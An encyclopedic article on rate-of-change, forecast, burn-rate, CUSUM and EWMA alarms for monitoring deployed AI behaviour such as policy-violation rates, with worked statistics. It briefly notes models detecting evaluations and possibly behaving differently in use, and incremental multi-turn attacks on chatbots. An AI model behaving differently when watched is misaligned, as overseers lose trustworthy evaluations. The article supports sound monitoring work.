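# Rate-of-change alarms for monitoring AI behaviour

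## What is measured and what an alarm is

A rate-of-change alarm alerts people when a measure of an AI system's behaviour rises or falls faster than a set limit. Teams that run chatbots, coding agents and other systems built on large language models track measures such as how often the system breaks its usage policy (the violation rate), refuses a harmless request, gives a wrong answer or takes an unauthorised action. The simplest alarm fires when the level of a measure is too high. If the violation rate is climbing quickly, a rate-of-change alarm might give people time to act before it reaches that level. It is less clear whether this works in practice, given noise and false alarms.

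Rate-of-change alarms are part of post-deployment monitoring. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define monitoring as any type of measurement, and "post-deployment" as the period after a system goes into at least partial operation. They give several reasons to measure at that stage: tests before release mostly take place in controlled conditions, the same input can produce different behaviour on different occasions, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues concluded that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary were still at an early stage, and they listed detecting drift among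 the open challenges.

### Metric series

A metric series is a measure of an AI system's behaviour recorded at successive times or conversation turns. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the general method, which reduces each completed interaction (the prompt, the response and any feedback) to one score for a property such as safety or reliability. The scores, in order, form a series that statisticians can analyse with the tools of industrial quality control. Three kinds of series matter here, and each misleads in a different way.

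In the simplest setup, a team runs a fixed test set through the system every day and counts the failures. Because the questions stay the same, a lasting change in the score points to a change in the system or in the grading. The score still varies from day to day. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two models 20 or 30 times each at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of words. The number of distinct answers was still 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Much of this is probably harmless rewording, so the figures are not violation rates, but they show that repeating the same test can give different results. Some metrics avoid most of this noise. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) measures how improbable a fixed text of 31,000 tokens (words or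 word fragments) is under the model, which produces a nearly noiseless series.

A team can also score live traffic by having a classifier or a second language model rate real conversations, then tracking the share that fail. This covers the situations users actually meet, including ones no test author thought of. However, the score reflects changes in the users as well as changes in the system. Xie lists shifts in prompts, user populations and retrieved documents as possible sources of movement, alongside model updates. The violation rate could double because a new group of users had arrived, even if the model had not changed. The score is also noisier on days with less traffic.

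Other series cover a single conversation or agent run, with one score per turn, step or token. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, built 100-turn dialogues in which a model had to keep track of budgets, stock and similar quantities. Each reply was scored, and each measure was averaged over a window, usually of 20 turns. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, followed AI agents through office and technical tasks. At each step they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had accessed, the most powerful tool it had used and whether anyone could undo its actions. Such series are short compared with those from a daily test, which can run for a year before anything goes wrong. The runs in *SafetyDrift* lasted 8.3 steps on average and never more than 25. A single run therefore has too little history to show what behaviour is normal, and the standard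 has to come from other runs.

### Action thresholds and control limits

That standard is the baseline, which is the average and spread of the metric series while the system behaves as accepted. Two different levels can be set above it, and people tend to call both "the threshold".

An action threshold is a fixed level, chosen by policy, at which someone must act. It reflects how much of a problem an organisation will tolerate and doesn't depend on how noisy the measurements are. Nicholson describes an example from earlier work on financial uses of language models, a "variance budget" that allows deviations of up to 5% in generated figures.

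A control limit is based on how much a measurement normally varies. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the idea for manufacturing in the 1920s, in the form of the control chart. IEEE's *Control charts* describes the chart as a plot of a measurement against time, with a centre line at the process average and upper and lower control limits three standard deviations above and below it. Readings between the limits count as the ordinary variation of a stable process, and a reading outside them is a reason to look for a cause.

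The choice of limits depends on how much risk of a false alarm is acceptable. According to NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, a reading from a stable, normally distributed process has a 0.00135 probability of exceeding the upper three-sigma limit (three standard deviations above the centre line). The same page calls the customary risk of about two in a thousand "purely arbitrary" and leaves managers to decide how many pointless investigations they will accept. It adds that readings inside the limits can still reveal a fault. For example, 25 readings in a row above the centre line followed by five below it would need explaining. Trend alarms likewise rely on information in the order of the readings that no single reading contains.

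### A running example

Suppose a team runs 1,000 test prompts through its system every day and counts policy violations. The baseline rate is 2%, or 20 violations a day. If the prompts are independent and equally likely to produce a violation (a simplification), the standard error of the daily violation rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the baseline rate and n is the number of prompts. That is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or 0.44 percentage points. *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)* places control limits three standard errors from the baseline by default, so the upper limit is 3.33%. The organisation's policy sets the action threshold at 5%.

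| Quantity | Rate | Violations per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline average | 2% | 20 |
| Standard deviation of one day's score | 0.44 points | 4.4 |
| Control limit (three sigma) | 3.33% | 33.3 |
| Action threshold | 5% | 50 |
| Ramp | 0.1 points a day | 1 more each day |

The true violation rate rises to 2.1% on day 1 and then by 0.1 percentage points a day. It passes the control limit on day 14, at 3.4%, and reaches the action threshold on day 30. The daily increase is one violation per thousand prompts, while chance alone typically moves the count by four or five.

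Because the two crossings are 16 days apart, any claim that a rate-of-change alarm warns earlier than a level alarm depends heavily on the level alarm's threshold. Almost any sensible method will look early compared with a level alarm at 5%, but one at 3.33% is much harder to beat.

The control limit also depends on the number of prompts per day, while the action threshold does not. With only 100 prompts a day, the standard deviation grows to 1.4 points and the control limit to 6.2%, which is above the action threshold, so the chart is useless as an early warning. With 10,000 prompts, the limit falls to 2.42%, and the ramp passes it on day 5. The absence of alarms also doesn't mean that behaviour is acceptable. A system with a stable violation rate of 6% would have a control limit of about 8.3% and could stay below it for months while exceeding the action threshold every day.

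The calculation also assumes that the standard deviation covers all the ordinary variation, which it may not. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* reports a test on a small language model in which the limits were 12 to 20 standard deviations from the baseline, yet the alarm still fired on a healthy training run in each of three trials. The limits reflected only the noise within single runs, and healthy runs with different random seeds differed from one another by more than that.

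### Kinds of change and kinds of alarm

The true level can change in two standard ways. A ramp, as in the example, is a steady change. A step is a sudden, lasting change, such as a jump from 2% to 5% on the day a new model version goes live.

The slope of a series is the change in its level per unit of time, and acceleration is the change in the slope per unit of time. On the ramp, the slope is a constant 0.1 points a day, so the acceleration is zero except at the start. On the step, the slope is steep for one day and zero afterwards, even though the violation rate remains at 5%. A rate alarm fires when the estimated slope exceeds a limit, and an acceleration alarm fires when the estimated acceleration exceeds a limit of its own. Both rely on estimates because the team sees only noisy daily scores, not the true violation rate.

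Accumulating charts, of which CUSUM and EWMA are the best known, instead add up or average departures from the baseline over time, so many small excesses can together set off an alarm. Xie gives a description general enough to cover all of these methods. The monitor computes a statistic from the scores so far and raises an alarm the first time it passes a limit, which is chosen to control false alarms. How to respond to an alarm is a separate decision. Escalation means passing the alarm to a stronger response, from a logged ticket to human review to stopping the system.

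### How to time an alarm fairly

The in-control run length is the average number of observations between false alarms when nothing has changed. For the upper limit in the running example, the normal curve implies a false alarm about once in 740 days. But counts of rare events have a longer tail on the high side, and an exact calculation for 34 or more violations in 1,000 prompts gives about once in 410 days. This error grows as events become rarer, and unauthorised actions by an AI agent might well be as rare as the events in NIST's example, a count that averages 0.8. There, the three-sigma rule gives a false alarm with probability 0.009, several times the nominal risk.

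Detection delay is the time from the start of a real change to the alarm. Lead time is the time from the alarm to the moment when the series crosses the action threshold or the harm occurs. If the control chart in the example fires on day 14, the delay is 13 days and the lead time is 16. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* records a negative lead time when an alarm comes after the breach. Şenol sets a stricter test for in-conversation monitors. An alarm within 33 turns of a change counts as a detection, but a signal counts as an "early warning" only if it also precedes the alarm on accuracy in the same dialogue, stays within its permitted false-alarm rate, and does both across several models.

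Moving the limit closer to the baseline shortens the detection delay but causes more false alarms. With the example's limit at two standard deviations (2.89%), the ramp passes it on day 9 instead of day 14, but false alarms occur about once a month. An alarm five days earlier is therefore evidence of a better method only when both methods have the same false-alarm rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) sets its limits to keep missed detections rare, and its false-alarm rate is correspondingly high.

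*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) compares five detectors fairly by adjusting them to a common in-control run length before comparing how long they take to notice that a language model has started to make things up. The unit of a false-alarm limit matters because a generated text in this data has about 120 tokens, so a detector that checks every token has about 120 chances to raise a false alarm on each text. A limit of 1% per text is therefore roughly 120 times as strict as a limit of 1% per token.

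Even at equal false-alarm rates, average delay can make a detector look better than it is, because the detector may be quick on the cases it catches but miss most of the others. Itkin's best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to flag the hallucinations they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. With the misses counted, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), on predicting failures in language model training, compares monitors at one false alarm per five healthy runs. Excluding a monitor that tracked the quantity used to define many of the failures, the best had a median lead time of 60% of a run's budget but caught only 41% of the failed runs.

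### Three positions

Some people would set an alarm on the slope or acceleration of a series of scores, which should give earlier warning because the series changes direction before it reaches a dangerous level. Others would add up departures from the baseline. They argue that slope estimates from noisy scores are unsteady, and that a running total of small excesses detects a slow climb more reliably. A third group would judge the present state and the next action, because a single step can do the harm whatever the trend. Dhodapkar and Pishori, for example, estimate the chance that an agent will commit a violation within five steps, given its current state.

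Much of this disagreement can be tested. The methods can be compared at the same false-alarm rate to see which detects the ramp soonest. Observing real AI systems can show whether their behaviour drifts in ramps or mostly jumps in steps, which leave no gradual rise to detect. Researchers have also tried trend alarms, and their results can show whether the alarms gave useful lead times. In production, users, prompts and models keep changing, so it is uncertain whether a baseline stays stable long enough to support any of the three.

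## The case for alarms on the rate of change

In the running example, an alarm at the 5% action threshold gives no warning for 29 days, while the violation rate more than doubles. It fires on day 30, the same day as the breach, so the lead time is zero. Anyone who plotted the daily scores would probably notice the climb well before that, and a rate alarm automates this check.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns in *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* against relying only on fixed thresholds, because gradual drift, such as an agent slowly handing more and more cases to humans, can become large without crossing any of them. It recommends comparing behaviour with a regularly updated baseline rather than measuring its slope. But a moving baseline can hide a steady rise. If the true violation rate rises by 0.1 points a day, a baseline that averages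 the previous seven days rises with it, and each new day's rate is only 0.4 points above the baseline. That is less than one standard deviation of the daily score. The slope stays at 0.1 points a day however far the rate has climbed, so measuring it can still reveal the rise.

A rate-of-change alarm also doesn't require agreement on a normal starting level. Suppose three deployments of the same chatbot have violation rates of 0.5%, 2% and 4% because their users ask for different things. A shared control limit of 3.33% would flag the 4% deployment on most days, but the 0.5% deployment could climb by 0.1 points a day for four weeks before passing it. With a limit on the slope, a climb of 0.1 points a day is judged the same way in all three deployments.

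This matters even more for single conversations, which have little history. *HoloAegis*, a 2026 proposal for filtering unsafe conversations, keeps two running averages of a conversation's embedding, the list of numbers that represents its meaning. One average responds quickly to new turns and the other slowly, and the filter raises an alert when they differ by more than a set amount. Each conversation is therefore compared with its own earlier turns. A harmless change of subject could presumably separate the averages too.

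### Building a rate alarm

A team starts by choosing a metric whose rise has a clear meaning, such as the share of prompts in a fixed test set that lead to a policy violation. It then keeps the sampling consistent, ideally running the same number of prompts at the same interval, so that every score is about equally reliable. With live traffic, the calculation should give less weight to scores from low-volume days.

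Next, the team fits a straight line to the last n scores by least squares, the method that minimises the total squared vertical distance between the line and the points. If yᵢ is the score on day tᵢ, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages over the window, the slope is

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Noise alone will tilt this line up or down, so the team needs to know how much tilt to expect. For independent scores at equal intervals, each with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope is

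σ√(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

In the running example σ is 0.44 points, so 13 days of data give the estimated slope a standard error of 0.033 points a day. The ramp's slope of 0.1 is three times that. A rate alarm set at three standard errors should therefore fire around day 13, which is 17 days before the violation rate reaches 5%. The estimate has only about an even chance of exceeding the limit on that day, because the expected slope is almost exactly at the limit. The ramp also passes the three-sigma control limit on day 14, so the rate alarm's lead over that limit is only about a day.

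The length of the window matters a great deal:

| Days in window | Standard error of slope (points a day) | Ramp's slope, in standard errors | Smallest slope that reaches three standard errors (points a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 0.084 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| 13 | 0.033 | 3.0 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.009 | 10.7 | 0.03 |

Comparing one day with the next is nearly useless here, because the noise is about six times the daily rise. Doubling the window cuts the standard error by a factor of almost three. But a longer window reacts more slowly to a new ramp. On day 13, a 30-day window still holds 17 days of scores from before the ramp began.

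A slope can also work with a test that is too small for a daily control chart. With 100 prompts a day, the control limit in the running example was 6.2%, above the action threshold. With the same number of prompts, a slope over 28 days has a standard error of 0.033 points a day, so the ramp reaches three standard errors on day 28, two days before the breach. Averaging several weeks of scores would also help the control chart.

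The formula also weakens the claim that slopes need no baseline, because σ depends on the deployment's violation rate. The standard deviation of a daily score is 0.62 points for the deployment at 4% and 0.22 points for the one at 0.5%. A shared limit of 0.1 points a day over 13 days is about two standard errors for the first but six for the second, so nearly all the false alarms would come from the first. A team can avoid this by setting the limit in standard errors and estimating σ separately for each deployment, from the average violation rate in the window or from the scatter around the fitted line. The estimate is rough with 13 points, but it requires no earlier record of good behaviour.

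One high slope could be due to chance, so the team might require several in a row, for example three daily checks above the limit. This prevents fewer false alarms than one might expect, because a slope that is high by chance tends to stay high the next day. Two 13-day windows that end a day apart share 12 scores, and the correlation between their slopes is about 0.77 when nothing has changed.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter from its handbook on running large online services, also advises against duration requirements, but because the timer restarts whenever the measure briefly recovers. In its example, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, and an alert that needs ten unbroken minutes of errors never fires. Requiring three of the last five checks to exceed the threshold would avoid the restart.

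Finally, the team decides who receives the alarm. AWS suggests sending performance anomalies to automated investigation, behavioural anomalies to human review and security anomalies to immediate escalation. With 17 days to spare, a ticket that someone reads the next morning is probably enough. The ticket should stay open until a person closes it, because the slope returns to zero once the violation rate levels off, even at 4.9%. The team can also use the slope as a condition on another alarm. In a design from the monitoring company Splunk, an alarm on a persistently high level fires only if the measure is not already falling.

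### Forecasting when the threshold will be reached

A rise of 0.1 points a day is more urgent at 4.8% than at 1%, because the system at 4.8% will reach the action threshold in two days and the one at 1% will take 40. Dividing the remaining distance by the slope takes this into account:

time to threshold = (threshold − current level) / slope

On day 13 of the ramp, the true level and slope put the breach (5 − 3.3) / 0.1, or 17, days away. The team has only estimates of both. Two standard errors either side of the estimated slope gives a range of 0.034 to 0.166 points a day, which puts the breach between 10 and 49 days away. Allowing for error in the current level widens that to roughly 8 to 61 days. By day 20 the forecast is 10 days, with a range of about 5 to 20. With only 7 days of ramp data, the range for the slope includes zero, so the forecast has no upper limit. All these ranges are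 slightly too narrow, because the daily count varies more as the violation rate rises.

Engineers already use such forecasts to monitor computer disks, where a fixed threshold often fires too early. Robust Perception, a consultancy that works with the monitoring software Prometheus, complains of disk-space alerts that arrive weeks or even months before the disk fills. An alert based on a forecast can fire only when little time remains.

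Prometheus has two functions for this. According to Prometheus' *Query functions*, `deriv` fits a line by simple linear regression and returns its slope per second, while `predict_linear` extends the line to a chosen time in the future. Both are meant for gauges, measures such as temperature that can go down as well as up, so a daily violation rate would qualify. The slope in the running example would appear as about 0.0000012 points a second. Both functions return a result from as few as two samples and give no standard error, so a team has to work out separately whether the slope is more than noise.

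Onikute (2026), in *Exploring the predict_linear function*, describes a typical alert that fits a line to the last three hours of free disk space, projects it 24 hours ahead and fires if the predicted space stays below zero for five minutes. Onikute notes that a longer window makes the prediction less sensitive to noise but slower to pick up a change of trend. He recommends the function only for slow, roughly linear changes, and not for measures such as processor load, because a line cannot predict sudden spikes.

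Grafana's *Alerting on forecasts*, documentation for another monitoring product, describes a slower version for disks that uses 14 days of data to forecast 7 days ahead. In the running example, these settings would on average first predict a violation rate above 5% on day 24, leaving six days to act. A separate Grafana example uses a more elaborate forecasting model and compares the upper bound of the forecast with the threshold, to allow for uncertainty. Similarly, adding two standard errors to the straight-line forecast would bring the alarm forward to day 15. False alarms should be very rare with either setting, since a system with a stable violation rate of 2% would trigger one only if the forecast error exceeded five standard errors.

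Disks are a favourable case, though, because a disk's free space is known almost exactly and often shrinks steadily as data accumulates. An AI system's violation rate is estimated from a sample, and tomorrow's change may not resemble today's.

### Burn-rate alerts

Google's burn-rate alerts look like another precedent for rate alarms. They are based on a service level objective (SLO), a target such as "99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days". The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the number of failures the service can have and still meet the target. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the error rate the target allows. At a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts 30 days, and at 10 it lasts three days.

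Suppose engineers want an urgent alert when a service uses 2% of its 30-day error budget in one hour. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so even use would take 1/720 of the budget each hour. Using 2% in an hour is 0.02 × 720 = 14.4 times as fast, which is a burn rate of 14.4. At that rate, the whole budget would be gone in 50 hours. For a 99.9% target, it means an error rate of 1.44%.

Google's rule fires only when the burn rate exceeds 14.4 over both the last hour and the last five minutes. The one-hour window checks that the service has lost enough of its error budget to matter, and the five-minute window checks that the loss is continuing. Once the errors stop, the alert clears within about five minutes, whereas the one-hour window alone could keep it active for an hour. Google adds slower rules for smaller problems, the slowest of which opens a ticket for a burn rate of 1 sustained over three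 days. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* uses the same two windows and the same limit.

Whether a burn-rate alert counts as a rate alarm depends on which series is considered. If engineers plot the total number of failed requests since the start of the month, the slope of the line is the number of failures per hour. The burn rate is that slope divided by the number of failures allowed per hour, so the alert sets a limit on the slope of a cumulative total. But when traffic is steady, failures per hour are proportional to the error rate, so the same alert is also a level alarm on the error rate, averaged over an hour.

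A service with a constant error rate of 2% would set off Google's burn-rate alarm. If the error rate rose fivefold from 0.01% to 0.05%, none of Google's rules would fire, because the service would still be within its budget. In the running example, if the allowed rate is 5%, the baseline has a burn rate of 0.4 and the ramp reaches a burn rate of 1 on day 30, the same day the ordinary level alarm fires. Google's experience is therefore good evidence for averaging a level over two windows, but weak evidence for watching the slope of a violation rate.

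The numbers don't transfer easily either. With an allowed rate of 5%, a burn rate of 14.4 would require violations on 72% of prompts. With rare events, such as unauthorised actions by AI agents, a single failure can produce a very high burn rate. Google describes a service with a 99.9% target that receives ten requests an hour. One failed request makes that hour's error rate 10%, which is a burn rate of 100, and uses 13.9% of the month's budget. Google suggests, among other things, generating artificial traffic, which is roughly what a daily test set does, but warns that successful artificial requests can hide a fault that affects only real users.

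### Proposals for AI systems

*Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (Fadli, 2025) contains the most direct proposal for a rate alarm on AI behaviour. Fadli argues that an AI system's behaviour tends to become more disordered unless developers continually correct it. If that is true, it makes sense to monitor how quickly the disorder increases.

The monitor sorts a model's replies into five categories: helpful and aligned, helpful but misaligned, justified refusal, unjustified refusal, and off-topic. The sorting is done by a classifier, a version of the small language model T5 that Fadli trained on 1,500 labelled replies and that reached 94.2% accuracy on validation data. If pᵢ is the share of replies in category i, the "ethical entropy" is

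S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy, measured in nats, is 0 when every reply falls into one category and about 1.61 when they are spread evenly over all five. For each new prompt, the alert procedure collects 50 replies, calculates their entropy, S, and compares it with the previous value. A change of more than 0.001 nats in either direction triggers an alert and retraining. Fadli suggests a limit below 0.0005 for safety-critical systems and 0.002 for less important ones.

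Fadli reports that, across four model families, final entropy averaged 0.70 nats for less-aligned models and 0.12 nats for models with full safety training. Entropy drifted by 0.012 to 0.013 nats per step in the less-aligned models and by at most 0.001 in the others. On these figures, a limit of 0.001 nats per step would separate the two groups well.

The drift figures can't show that real models drift steadily, because they come from a 1,000-step simulation in which Fadli assumed that entropy in the less-aligned models grew at a constant rate. That rate also couldn't have lasted, since growth of 0.013 nats a step would pass the maximum of 1.61 nats after about 124 steps. In Fadli's simulated chatbot case, entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.68 nats over 500 interactions. That averages 0.0007 nats a step, which is below the default alarm limit. The limit is also much smaller than the noise in 50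 replies from a well-behaved model.

Entropy is also a questionable measure of harm, and a rate alarm can be no better than the metric it tracks. A model whose every reply is misaligned has an entropy of zero, the same as a perfectly aligned one. A model that correctly answers half its prompts and correctly refuses the other half has an entropy of 0.69 over the whole set, about the same as Fadli's less-aligned models.

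*Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) proposes GAUGE, a monitor for chatbots that children use. It is meant to catch conversations that gradually deepen a child's distress without openly toxic language. As the chatbot writes, GAUGE reads the probabilities the model assigns to a list of emotional words, averages them over the reply, and calculates two scores. Negative Risk Shift measures how closely the pattern of probabilities matches a direction learned from dialogues labelled safe or harmful. Absolute Risk Potential measures how strongly the risky words stand out compared with their usual levels.

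On a test set of dialogues with context-dependent harms, the best version of GAUGE had a 67% chance of ranking a harmful dialogue as riskier than a safe one. The chance was 59% for Llama Guard 3, a widely available safety classifier, and would be 50% for guessing. On 299 prompts unsuitable for children, harmful requests succeeded 6% of the time with GAUGE and 97% of the time with Llama Guard 3. Park and colleagues acknowledge that GAUGE might also score a supportive reply, such as "I understand why you feel hopeless", as risky.

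GAUGE calculates Negative Risk Shift from a single reply. Despite its name, the metric measures which way that reply leans, not a change between two times. The results suggest that the direction of a reply is useful information, but they don't show whether a change from turn to turn would give earlier warning.

Other designs do compare one time with another. *MOSS* (2026), a monitor for search and recommendation systems in production, compares the average of the last 7 days with that of the last 30. It warns when quality scores have fallen by 1.0 point or the alert rate has risen by 10 percentage points. The gap between the two averages is a form of slope estimate. On a steady ramp, the 7-day average lags the present by about 3 days and the 30-day average by about 14.5, so the gap equals about 11.5 days of change. The alert rate would therefore have to rise by nearly 0.9 percentage points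 a day to trigger the warning. The ramp in the running example would produce a gap of less than 1.2 points and never trigger it.

*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) applies the idea to attacks in which a user asks for slightly more each time. It adds 0.2 to a conversation's risk score if the risk has risen on at least three consecutive turns, and blocks the request when the total reaches 0.7. Three unrelated scores will be in rising order one time in six by chance, so it makes sense that the bonus is too small to block a request by itself.

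Some conversations appear to show a rise in risk that an alarm could detect. In *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026), the average predicted risk of harmful conversations climbed from 0.21 to 0.83 as the violation approached, while the average for harmless ones stayed between 0.06 and 0.14.

### Alarms on acceleration

Some AI developers' safety policies set thresholds on rates, such as a sustained doubling of the speed of AI research. That speed is a rate of change, so a doubling is an acceleration, which someone has to estimate from imperfect measurements.

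*Agent Drift* (2026) offers a reason to watch acceleration in everyday behaviour. It argues that when AI agents share a memory, changes in their behaviour feed back into later decisions and speed up further change. If so, an acceleration alarm might fire while the rate of change is still modest.

Two related papers measure rates of change in AI models, but neither raises an alarm when a measure of behaviour accelerates over time. *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares how abruptly different designs of medical agent react by measuring their "escalation jerk", the largest change in an agent's pressure to escalate between two consecutive steps. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) calculates the velocity, acceleration and jerk of a model's internal activity from one layer of the network to the next, rather than over time, to help distinguish correct answers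 from incorrect ones.

Noise seriously limits alarms on acceleration. Estimating acceleration means fitting a curve instead of a line, and the standard error becomes σ√(720 / (n(n² − 1)(n² − 4))). With 13 days of data in the running example, three standard errors come to 0.059 points per day per day. A drift that started from rest and accelerated at that rate would pass the 5% threshold around day 10, before all 13 days of data had been collected. An acceleration alarm set at three standard errors could fire before the breach only if the drift were slow enough to allow at least five weeks of data first.

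## The case for accumulating departures from a baseline

Slope estimates are noisier than averages, and acceleration estimates are noisier still. Quality-control statisticians therefore prefer to measure how far the scores have moved from a known baseline, and to add up those departures day by day. On day 13 of the ramp in the running example, the estimated slope is about three standard errors above zero. The same 13 scores average 0.7 points above the 2% baseline. The standard error of that average is 0.44/√13, or 0.12 points, so the excess is 5.7 standard errors. The slope does not measure this excess, because it would be the same if every score were a point higher.

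A small step shows the loss even more plainly. Suppose the violation rate jumps from 2% to 2.44%, which is one standard deviation of the daily score, and stays there. The day-to-day changes contain the jump only once, mixed with the noise of two readings. Adding them up doesn't help, because everything between the first and last readings cancels:

(x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) = xₙ − x₁

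The distance from the baseline averages one standard deviation every day. After nine days, the total excess is about nine standard deviations, and the noise in that total is three standard deviations.

### CUSUM and EWMA

E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published the best-known accumulating method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, in 1954. A plain running total would wander a long way by chance, since noise accumulates too. Page's chart therefore subtracts a small allowance each day and never lets the total fall below zero. If zₜ is the score on day t, measured in standard deviations above the baseline, the one-sided chart for detecting rises calculates

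Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

starting from S₀ = 0, and fires when Sₜ exceeds h. The reference value k is the daily allowance, and h is the limit. Documentation for the statistical software SAS describes a common way of choosing them: the user decides how long the chart should run, on average, before a false alarm and before it detects a shift of a given size.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, which S. W. Roberts introduced in 1959, keeps an average in which older scores gradually lose weight:

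Zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁

It starts from the baseline and fires when Zₜ differs from the baseline by more than Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)), where σ is the standard deviation of one score and L sets the false-alarm rate. With λ = 0.133, today's score has a weight of 13.3%, yesterday's 11.5%, and the score from ten days ago 3.2%.

In the running example, the daily count averages 20 violations, with a standard deviation of 4.4. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 subtracts 22.2 from each day's count, adds the result to a running total, and fires when the total passes 22.1. An EWMA with λ = 0.133 and L = 2.856 fires when its weighted average passes 23.4. The invented counts below follow the ramp with a realistic amount of noise.

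| Day | True average | Violations counted | CUSUM total (limit 22.1) | EWMA (limit 23.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 16 | 0 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 22 | 26 | 3.8 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 23 | 20 | 1.6 | 20.3 |
| 4 | 24 | 29 | 8.4 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 21 | 7.2 | 21.4 |
| 6 | 26 | 31 | 16.0 | 22.7 |
| 7 | 27 | 25 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| 8 | 28 | 24 | 20.6 | 23.1 |
| 9 | 29 | 32 | 30.4 | 24.3 |

Both charts fire on day 9, although no single count reaches the control limit of 33.3. If the counts followed the ramp exactly, the CUSUM would still fire on day 9, five days before the ramp passes the control limit. With normal noise, this one-sided CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms than the control limit, about one every 930 days compared with one every 740. Skew in the counts makes false alarms more frequent for both.

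Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated how long each chart takes to detect steps of different sizes. Their charts signal falls as well as rises, which roughly doubles the false-alarm rate. The table gives the average number of observations before an alarm, with the steps expressed in terms of the running example.

| Step (standard deviations) | New violation rate | Limit on single readings | EWMA (λ = 0.133) | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
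|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 2% | 500 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 2.11% | 374 | 116 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 2.22% | 201 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 2.44% | 54.6 | 10.1 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 2.89% | 7.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.33% | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Accumulation helps most with small steps. A step of one standard deviation takes almost eight weeks to show up on a chart of single readings and about ten days on a CUSUM or EWMA chart. For a step of three standard deviations, the single-reading limit is slightly faster. Lucas and Saccucci found so little practical difference between CUSUM and EWMA that they recommended choosing on other grounds, such as which one an organisation already uses. To catch large steps as well, they suggested adding a limit on single readings at 4 to 4.5 standard deviations, which is far enough out to cause few extra false alarms.

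A CUSUM can start halfway to its limit so that it sooner detects a problem already present when monitoring begins, as might happen after a failed fix. This cuts the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 observations to 6.4, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 observations to 430. A team could restart the chart this way after each model update.

A larger test set would narrow the control limits and reduce the need to accumulate departures. Lucas and Saccucci saw little need for anything beyond an ordinary control chart when all the noise comes from sampling, but they considered EWMA useful when some of it has other causes. Changes in the grader, for example, may cause some of the variation between days, and more prompts wouldn't remove it.

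### Likelihood ratios and a chart for ramps

The amount that CUSUM adds each day has a precise meaning. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a score if the change has happened, divided by its probability if it hasn't. For normal noise and a step of δ standard deviations, the logarithm of this ratio is

δ(z − δ/2)

Apart from the constant factor δ, this is the CUSUM increment with k = δ/2. A chart with k = 0.5 therefore adds up the evidence for a step of one standard deviation. Resetting the total at zero is equivalent to choosing, each day, the start date that gives the strongest evidence for a change.

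The same reasoning gives a chart for a linear trend. Suppose a ramp began just after day τ, so that the expected departure is β standard deviations on the first day, 2β on the second, and so on. The size of β is unknown, so the chart uses the value that fits the scores best. If n days have passed since τ, the log-likelihood ratio is then

G = (Σ j·z₍τ₊ⱼ₎)² / (2Σ j²)

where j runs from 1 to n. To detect rises only, the chart ignores start dates for which the first sum is negative. It calculates G for every plausible start date and fires when the largest value passes a limit, which a team would usually set by simulation.

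For the nine invented counts, a ramp starting on day 1 gives G = 7.5 and an estimated rise of 1.02 violations a day. A start on day 2 fits slightly better, with G = 7.6 and a rise of 1.21. The true ramp starts on day 1 and rises by one violation a day, so the chart also estimates the start and the rate of rise fairly well.

This chart measures a slope, but it requires the line to start at the baseline. With 13 days of data and a known start date, the ramp's slope is 6.5 standard errors above zero, compared with 3.0 for a line that can start at any level. Most of the difference comes from knowing the normal level. Searching over start dates removes some of this advantage, because each extra date is another chance for noise to produce a high value.

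### What the optimality results prove

Statisticians have proved that no method can beat CUSUM on one version of the problem. In the usual set-up, which Pollak gives in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, independent observations follow one known distribution until an unknown time and another known distribution afterwards. The task is to minimise the average delay in detecting the change while keeping the in-control run length above a required minimum.

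Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, judged methods by their average delay in the worst case, across all possible change times and earlier observations. He proposed simple rules that approach the best possible delay as false alarms become rarer. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, showed that Page's rule is exactly optimal even when false alarms are not rare.

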